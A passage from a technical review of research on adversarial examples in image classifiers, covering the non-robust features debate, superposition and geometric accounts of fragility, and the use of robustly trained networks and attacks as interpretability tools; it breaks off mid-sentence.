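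Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images even without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. A new network trained only on the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabelled, with the wrong labels kept, classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace explains the results as distillation, in which one network is trained to copy another's outputs, because even wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them.

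Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison but reject the conclusion. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some horses on grass "frog", and a second network can learn from these mistakes that green suggests a frog. This works only because green is a useful clue. They also point out that the labels in Nakkiran's dataset come from a trained network's predictions too, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them. This seems a good answer to the idea that copying alone explains the result. But Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of patterns that people cannot see.

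### What the two sides agreed on

By the end of the discussion, both sides accepted that some adversarial examples come from bugs and others from useful patterns, although the original paper's title had suggested a choice between bugs and features. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They accepted that Nakkiran's examples come from bugs, and took the failure of those examples to transfer between models as further evidence that transfer is linked to useful patterns. Nakkiran accepted that standard attacks find useful patterns.

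Better training methods may remove the bugs, but networks will still be fragile as long as they learn every pattern that helps predict the label. It is unclear how much of a typical network's fragility comes from bugs and how much from these patterns. Nakkiran calls bugs abundant, but he needed an extra term in the attack to isolate them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features.

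Neither side had a satisfactory definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose one pixel is black, with value 0, in every photograph in a dataset, and we add 1,000 times that pixel's value to a robust feature. The new feature is just as useful, because the added term is zero on real photographs, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the pixel slightly. The formal definition therefore covers it as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature. Nakkiran called the definition "vacuous" because every dataset has features like this. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), a separate comment, made a similar point about mixtures of a good feature and a useless one.

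The experiments are better supported than the definition. If the fragile patterns were only mixtures of this kind, an attack would flip the useless part and leave the useful part alone. The new network would then learn to associate the useful part with the shifted label and do badly on the real test set. Goh and the original authors agree that the network's 43.7% accuracy rules out this explanation, and that finding a better definition is an open problem.

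### Whether the patterns help other kinds of learning

All of these experiments trained classifiers on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this is too easy a test of whether a feature is useful. For example, adding a meaningless mark to every training picture of a cat creates a pattern that predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with cats. They reason that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns without labels.

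They built robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, using the feature-matching method from the first experiment. They trained networks on each version in four ways: ordinary training with labels; contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, where it removes noise. For networks trained without labels, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features and measured the classifier's accuracy. They divided each score by the score from the original photographs and used the lowest of the four ratios as the measure of usefulness.

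On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features worked well for ordinary training with labels and badly for the other three methods. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

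Li and colleagues extracted both robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels, but only the robust features carried over well to other kinds of training. The result therefore reveals a difference between the two kinds of features that training with labels does not by itself explain. The earlier finding that non-robust features predict the labels of new photographs still stands. The disagreement is largely over the word "real", which Ilyas and colleagues use to mean predictive and Li and colleagues use to mean useful for many purposes.

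Li and colleagues also doubt the "robust" dataset. Networks that learned from it without labels were hardly robust, and even the classifier trained with labels did poorly against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the original test used ℓ2. This change lowers robust accuracy even for the best networks, so it may account for part of the drop. Still, the first experiment now looks weaker than the second.

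Non-robust features are part of a wider problem called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning share one cause, a tendency to learn rules that work on the usual test but not in harder conditions. They find similar behaviour in animals and students. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer had already described non-robust features as a special case of models relying on superficial correlations. But not all shortcuts are non-robust features, which small perturbations can reverse and people usually can't see. A green background, for example, is a shortcut to "frog", but anyone can see it and a tiny perturbation cannot turn it blue.

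Several papers from 2026 apply the idea of non-robust features beyond adversarial examples. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robustly trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks there. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds such features in medical and biological images. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026) argues that non-robust features, rather than memorisation, let attackers reconstruct images from a model's training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents a rival account based on superposition, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts.

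### Artefacts or knowledge that people lack

If networks can predict with patterns that no person can see, should science use those patterns too? *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far has been green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green before some future date and blue after it, so every emerald seen so far has also been grue. The same evidence fits both generalisations, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that date, and it is hard to say why. Mentioning a date is not enough to make "grue" artificial, because someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it) would need a date to define "green".

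W. V. Quine argued that evolution gave people a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense is roughly reliable because it helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to reject the ones they don't. Quine himself expected mature sciences to replace the intuitive sense of similarity with whatever predicts best. A network has no evolutionary history, and it may have learned other patterns that predict new cases just as well.

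Buckner's main example is protein folding. A chain of amino acids can fold in so many ways that some philosophers doubted whether people could ever derive the final shape from chemistry and physics. AlphaFold, a deep-learning system, won the field's main prediction contest at its first attempt. Buckner suggests it may have used features that people cannot grasp. If some sciences advance this way, scientists will be able to predict more and more without feeling that they understand. This is speculation, since Ilyas and colleagues experimented on photographs, and Buckner does not show that AlphaFold relies on non-robust features. He also takes "non-robust" to mean "incomprehensible to humans", but the formal definition refers only to small perturbations.

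The other possibility is that the patterns are artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is produced by the camera and isn't an object in the scene, but it can still be used to predict that there is a bright light nearby. So the test that non-robust features passed in 2019, predicting well on new photographs, cannot distinguish artefacts from real properties of the things photographed. The later result of Li and colleagues somewhat favours artefacts, since a real property of cats should help with more than one kind of training. But the result isn't conclusive, because a pattern can be real and still be useful for only one task.

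Buckner expects the answer to differ from one pattern to another. Photographers can recognise a lens flare and decide whether to remove it because they know how lenses scatter light. Buckner argues that machine-learning researchers urgently need a similar theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

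## Superposition and geometry as explanations of fragility

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but other researchers have looked for the cause of fragility in how the network stores what it has learned. This work goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper that found adversarial examples in deep networks. The paper is known mostly for its attack, but Szegedy and colleagues first reported a finding about single units, the individual numbers that a layer computes.

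Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that raised its value most and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for a network that classifies digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They then multiplied the units' values by random weights, added up the results, and collected the images that raised the sum most. These images seemed to have just as much in common. The team concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units, and that a layer's meaning lies in the whole space of its values.

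*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as single units, but this was judged by looking at pictures, and later measurements partly contradicted it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes randomly rotating AlexNet's activations, so that each unit became a mixture of the old ones. After the rotation, far less of the representation matched concepts that people could recognise, and for most concepts a single unit was a better detector than any mixture. Units therefore do have some special status, but many of them still respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is the leading explanation.

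### Many features in few dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 400 units has 400 dimensions, so at most 400 directions can be at right angles to one another. The layer can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. It works when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input.

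The drawback is interference. Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ. The layer's values are then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, the network projects h onto vⱼ and gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the correct reading. The rest is unwanted activation from every other feature that is present and overlaps with j.

Suppose 2,000 other features share the 400 dimensions with feature j. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√400, or 0.05, with either sign. An ordinary image might contain ten of the other features at full strength. Their contributions partly cancel, leaving about √10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16, and the network can get rid of this by ignoring any reading below 0.3. Now let an attacker change each of the 2,000 features by only 0.01, always in the direction that raises the reading:

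2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.

Feature j now registers as fully present in the network, although it is absent and no other feature has changed noticeably. If the same small changes had random signs, they would add up to about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this arithmetic to linear classifiers, and here it applies to features inside the network. The attack's ℓ2 size is √2,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.45, less than half the size of the change needed to add feature j directly.

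Elhage and colleagues studied this in a very small network that compresses a list of made-up features x and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative bias b removes small amounts of interference. When features were present most of the time, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As features became rarer, it stored more, at first by giving pairs of them opposite directions.

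Without superposition, the model reconstructs the first feature from the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap between features, and an attacker can exploit all of these small entries. When Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks with an ℓ2 size of 10% of the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Adversarial training did reduce superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks of 80% of the input's size. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much of the fragility of practical networks comes from superposition.

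### Doubts about the toy result

Vulnerability and superposition rose together in this experiment, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. A network that stores more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to work with.

Features per dimension, the measure of superposition, is also poorly suited to other networks, though this does little to weaken the toy result. It is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of W, divided by the number of dimensions. In many ReLU networks, doubling all the weights in a layer would quadruple this figure without changing any classification. But the toy network uses the same matrix to compress and rebuild its input, so the scale of W matters, and doubling it would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also have a measure for individual features that does not depend on scale, and it gives broadly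 similar results.

Results from real image classifiers pose a harder problem for the superposition explanation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and found that deep, narrow ones were more robust than wide, shallow ones for the same amount of computing. If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition makes networks fragile, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

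One reply is that a deep network need not have more superposition if it has as many neurons in total and learns the same features. But each narrow layer still has to carry the information about an image in fewer neurons. The experiment counts somewhat against the superposition account but does not refute it, because it did not measure superposition and every network in it was adversarially trained, which may itself change how much superposition there is.

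### Experiments that change one thing at a time

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 copies of the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions while lowering the chance that a feature is present from 100% to 10%. As features became rarer, superposition increased and the networks became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when features sat in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could have distorted the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make attacks harder, because fewer active ReLUs pass on a gradient, so the true effect of superposition is probably larger.

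Gorton and Lewis then tested the other direction by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, without changing how rare the features were. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable, and the overlaps between their features were about half as large on average. However, they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. Adversarial training may also help in ways unrelated to superposition.

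Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlaps more directly. Their toy network compresses its input into m dimensions, then picks which of k classes has the most evidence in that input. The right answer is always known, so they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k grew. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

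This last experiment does most to answer the worry that networks with more features merely give the attacker more to work with. The protected class is still there, and only its overlaps have gone. The overlaps also predict what an attack looks like. To turn class s into class t, the best ℓ2 attack changes each input in proportion to

wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ),

where wᵢ is the direction of the class that the input is evidence for. PGD knows nothing of this formula, but it found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

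The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck just before the last layer of vision transformers. For every class except the original and target classes, they compared how far each attack shifted the score with the shift predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images. Without a bottleneck, a network trained with light weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used about 29 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. Heavier weight decay cut this to 6 dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79.

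The last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier usually has enough dimensions to represent the ten classes in directions that don't overlap, yet the classifier still fails on every attacked image. Overlap between classes in that layer therefore can't be the main reason for its fragility, although overlap between features in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause fragility, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

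### Looking for superposition in real networks

Gorton and Lewis also studied versions of ResNet18, a common image network, trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds the layer's values from a few of them. More superposition should make the values harder to rebuild. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks when allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions per input.

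Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features than clean images did, as the interference account predicts. In the last stage of ResNet18, a clean image activated 126 features on average, while a PGD image activated 351. An FGSM image activated only 128, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to FGSM being the weaker attack.

Gorton and Lewis could not do the most important experiment, which is to raise or lower superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changes. They therefore cannot say how much of a real network's fragility superposition causes. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they used the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy. They could think of nothing else in a robust network that would lower this error, but low-rank representations, which vary in fewer dimensions, might lower it on their own. In their 2026 work on diffusion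 models, Huang and colleagues used the same approach and found that generated training images made a robust classifier's representations easier to disentangle, but these representations also had low rank.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) casts more doubt on a simple link between superposition and fragility. It uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and defines superposition as needing more neurons than the layer has. By that measure, adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for the size of the network, but on simple tasks it can leave the network with more features than before. The toy experiments support a causal link, but in real networks even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. Nobody has yet explained why deep, narrow networks are more robust.

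### Confident regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues look at the space of images instead of the space of a layer's values. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, including images that don't look like anything. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of "cat" passes 90%.

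They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 against 20, takes one figure from each method, but the gap is very large with either method alone. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's region fills more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

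"Dimension" has a loose meaning here. A network's output changes continuously, so every image classified with more than 90% confidence has a small ball of similar images around it that also pass the threshold. Strictly speaking, the region of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

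A region that spreads in more directions is closer to everything else. If a region covers d of D dimensions, a random image will differ from it in each of the D − d missing dimensions. The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the squared distance is at least about (D − d)/6, which is 509 when D is 3,072 and d is 20. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the region as an ellipsoid and found that the squared distance falls to about 50 when it has all 3,072 dimensions. That is still far more than an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 can cover, which is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model gets the trend right but doesn't show that attacks of the usual size will succeed.

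The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, and that these regions are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found that both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to that of the RobustBench record holder. The squared distance went from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs.

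The two tests are not independent. If a tiny change turns any noise image into a "cat", the samples will still be almost pure noise, which spreads in every direction. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically classify photographs correctly with only 60% to 70% confidence, while ordinary networks do so with 95% or more. Some of the difference in dimension may reflect this lower confidence. Since the 18 networks differ in many other ways, the results do not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

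### Where the accounts conflict

If non-robust features cause fragility, the problem starts with the data, and giving the network more dimensions would not solve it. The superposition account instead attributes fragility to the network having too few dimensions to represent its features separately. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

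Each account is clearly right in a toy example. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can give every feature its own weight, with no compression, and still be fragile because most of the evidence is weak. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, the data allow a completely robust classifier, and the fragility comes only from compression. Both mechanisms are therefore possible, and the dispute is about which one causes more of the fragility in classifiers of photographs.

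The relabelling experiment, in which networks learned real classes from perturbations alone, is the best evidence for the data account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain it, because the perturbations might contain mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. Superposition does offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs in the toy task were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples might then exploit feature overlaps specific to one network.

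*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by the independent researcher Adam Elimadi, tries to join the two accounts. Elimadi gave the toy network 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop the 70 weak features and keep the strong ones, and with fewer features to store, it had less superposition. On this view, less superposition is a by-product of dropping fragile features rather than the reason for the robustness. Ordinary training kept all 100 features when they were rare enough, so the attacks did cause the network to drop the weak ones. But the set-up almost guaranteed this result. The attack's ℓ2 budget works out at around 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could erase or invent any of them.

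Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot fully explain fragility, because robust networks shrink their entire confident region instead of only ignoring certain patterns. This objection is not conclusive either, because a few large variances can sharply lower the participation ratio. Suppose the samples are pure noise, with a variance of 1/12 in each of the 3,072 directions. Raising the variance in one direction to 100, roughly what happens if some images are much brighter overall than others, lowers the ratio from 3,072 to about 13. A network that relies only on robust features needs large, coordinated changes before it becomes confident, and these could lower the ratio in the same way.

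To separate the accounts, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real classifier without adversarial training, while training on the same photographs and keeping the same clean accuracy. If interference is the main cause, robust accuracy should rise well above zero. If robust accuracy stays near zero, they would next repeat the relabelling experiment with perturbations made for the network with reduced superposition. If a new network still learns the real classes from those perturbations, the fragile patterns must be in the data. Testing the dimensional account would take a separate experiment, in which training shrinks the confident regions directly, without using attacks.

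A negative result would be hard to interpret, because an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Robust accuracy might stay at zero after the interference is removed because the attack switches to non-robust features that were already present. The experimenter would also have to check whether the perturbations still followed the overlaps between features, as Stevinson and colleagues did in their bottlenecked networks.

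## Robustly trained networks as tools for interpretability

Adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to inspect, and researchers can use this side effect even though they disagree about why networks are fragile. The clearest change is in the input gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Attackers use this gradient to decide how to alter an image. Colouring each pixel by the strength of its effect produces a saliency map, which people use to judge which parts of an image mattered to a decision.

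When Tsipras and colleagues drew saliency maps in 2018, the maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of objects for robustly trained ones. The team had only scaled the values and clipped the extremes. They also ran PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. The resulting adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original for ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for robustly trained ones. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) argue that highly robust networks have clearer maps, however they acquire their robustness.

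### Why the gradients look different

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that people ignore small changes to an image, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on what people can see. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more precise account, which starts from the common assumption that photographs fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, but most lead off the surface, to images that never occur in the data.

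Take images of just two pixels that always have equal values, and a classifier whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (1, 1) and (51, −49) give the same score on every image in the data, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either pair. The gradient of this score is simply the pair of weights, and the second pair splits into two parts:

(51, −49) = (1, 1) + (50, −50).

The part (50, −50) responds only to differences between the two pixels. No real image has such differences, but an attacker can create them. Changing each pixel by 0.01 can shift the first classifier's score by 0.02 and the second's by 1. Training that penalises large gradients will remove the (50, −50) part without reducing accuracy, and leave a gradient that points along the data.

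Srinivas and colleagues proved a general version of this. Write the gradient g as a part along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. For very small random noise,

(average squared effect of off-surface noise) / (average squared effect of all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

In the example, this ratio is zero for the first classifier and 5,000/5,002 for the second. A classifier is therefore insensitive to off-surface changes exactly when its gradient lies along the surface.

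The proof doesn't show that robust training produces this property in real networks, so the team tested it on CIFAR-10 with several training methods at increasing strength. At first the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Stronger training reduced the off-surface sensitivity and left sensitivity along the surface roughly constant. Even stronger training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply. The team also compared the gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would move a noisy image to make it more plausible. The two were most alike at intermediate training strength, so more robustness does not always mean clearer gradients.

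They also claim that the best possible classifier ignores anything unrelated to the label, such as a background that is equally common in every class. In one test, they added the letter "A" to handwritten digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robustly trained network.

This account conflicts somewhat with the evidence for non-robust features. Srinivas and colleagues think that moderately robust networks resemble the most accurate possible classifier, but in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier depends on the weak features that adversarial training removes. The two views may be compatible, because Srinivas and colleagues define their ideal classifier on images with added noise, which could hide faint patterns. They also acknowledge that they cannot rigorously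 explain why robust training reduces off-surface sensitivity first.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain robust networks' clearer attribution maps by the shape of the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular. In a linear classifier, the gradient is always perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the shortest route to a different answer. In a deep network, the gradient may be perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of some piece of the boundary elsewhere. Robust training smooths the boundary, so the gradient gives better information about the nearest part of it.

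To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The average distance between the two was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Some of this drop may have occurred because robust training shrinks gradients, which also reduces the distance between them. The gradients cannot all have been scaled to length 1 to remove this effect, because two vectors of that length are at most 2 apart.

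### Recovering images from a representation

Saliency maps describe single decisions. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what the network computes just before its final linear classifier. They call this list of numbers R(x) the representation of image x. If it captures what is in a picture, two pictures with nearly the same representation should look alike. They tested this with the feature-matching method behind the "robust" CIFAR-10 dataset, changing one image, x₁, to match the representation of another, x₂:

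minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With an ordinary network, the resulting image still looked like x₁, even though its representation was almost the same as that of x₂. With a robustly trained network, the image looked like x₂. This was true when starting from different photographs or from random noise, and even when x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data. A robust representation is therefore approximately invertible, meaning that the main content of an image can be recovered from it.

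Engstrom and colleagues could not closely match the target's representation until they allowed changes to the input far larger than the training budget. Robust training had therefore affected the representation well beyond the region it directly controlled, so its limit on how much the representation can change within that budget is not the only reason a robust network passes this test.

Inversion can also blend two images. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the representations of two images in varying proportions and inverted each result. The inverted images changed plausibly from one original to the other, without the ghostly overlap that comes from averaging the pixels of, say, a dog and a bird.

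They then studied single entries of the representation. To see what entry i responds to, they started from some image x₀ and followed the gradient to make that entry as large as possible:

maximise over δ: R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ.

Using gradient ascent to find an image that strongly activates one entry of an ordinary network's representation usually gives meaningless patterns. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, but then it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. On a robustly trained network, gradient ascent worked without these constraints. The same entry produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the entry most. Stopping the ascent early made it possible to add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and keep the rest of it.

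Most of the evidence is pictures that readers judge by eye. Szegedy and colleagues judged single units the same way, and later measurements partly contradicted their conclusions. Engstrom and colleagues have a stronger case, because they compared two kinds of network using the same procedure and checked the features against real photographs. But they did not measure how often people could name a feature correctly, or whether knowing the feature helped them predict the network's errors.

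### One classifier as an image generator

The same group extended this work in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). To generate an image of class y, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of that class, then ran PGD to lower the classifier's loss for y. The generated image was, in effect, a targeted adversarial example with a large perturbation.

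To repair a photograph with a missing region, they lowered the same loss but added a penalty for changing the undamaged pixels:

minimise over x′: L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂.

The mask m is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the penalty ignores the damaged region. With similar formulas, they turned horses into zebras, sketches into realistic pictures and small images into larger ones. The gain was sometimes small, as when their enlarged images scored 21.53 on a standard measure of how closely an enlarged image matches the original, against 21.30 for ordinary interpolation.

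Santurkar and colleagues' generated ImageNet pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one measure but much worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another network classifies the pictures confidently, was 259.0, against BigGAN's 233.1. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and should be low, was 36.0, against BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score is probably high because, as Santurkar and colleagues noted, their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so also tend to make the grading network confident.

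The ImageNet classifier that produced these pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can evidently learn what a class looks like well enough to draw it without classifying photographs reliably. The pictures still reveal something about what the network uses, and failures can be especially informative. For example, the method for turning horses into zebras failed with some classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and Santurkar and colleagues attributed this kind of failure to the classifiers relying on backgrounds instead of animals.

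Later work used these gradients mainly to make better images. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) steered a diffusion model with a robustly trained classifier and got better images than with an ordinary classifier. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which keeps its accuracy high and still lets it guide image synthesis.

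### Attacks that people can describe

Attacks can also be used to inspect a network without changing how it is trained. Standard adversarial perturbations are poorly suited to this because they usually look like noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks made of visible features that a person could describe. A natural example is the ringlet butterfly, whose wing spots look like eyes and startle predators.

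Casper and colleagues changed the internal values of an image generator instead of changing pixels. The generator turned those values into a patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph, and gradient descent adjusted the values until the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. The patch had to work on many photographs and in many positions, so it could not depend on the details of one picture.

The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that it classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. But the patches might have worked because of a pattern that people could not see. To check, the team pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence.

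This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the explanation led to a new prediction that could have failed. It still doesn't show how often such explanations are right. For most of these attacks, the team tried up to ten natural objects, chose one, and displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which it worked best. They call the evaluation a proof of concept.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) sets a harder test, with 12 planted faults of three types. A planted fault, or trojan, makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. Since the experimenters know the trigger, they can check whether an interpretability tool helps people find it. Saliency methods only highlight parts of existing images, so they cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from those images, though tools that construct images from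 scratch might. The seven existing tools of this second kind did better than saliency methods but left much room for improvement.

Attacks also overlap with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the decision to change. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. An adversarial example has the same form, and Wang and colleagues describe counterfactual examples as adversarial examples with a meaningful change. For an ordinary image classifier, the smallest change that alters the answer is usually meaningless to a person. Robust training makes such changes more meaningful. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) shows a map of a handwritten 3 in which dark spots mark the missing strokes that would turn it into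 a 6.

Wang and colleagues used attacks to improve explanations of ordinary networks as well. Integrated gradients, a common explanation method, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Wang and colleagues instead started the path at the nearest adversarial example. The share of the resulting map that fell inside a box drawn around the object rose from 50% to 54% for an ordinary network, and from 65% to 74% for a robustly trained one.

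### Attacks on the explanations themselves

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), the attacker wants to change the explanation and leave the answer alone. Write I(x) for the saliency map of image x and D for the difference between two maps. The attack is

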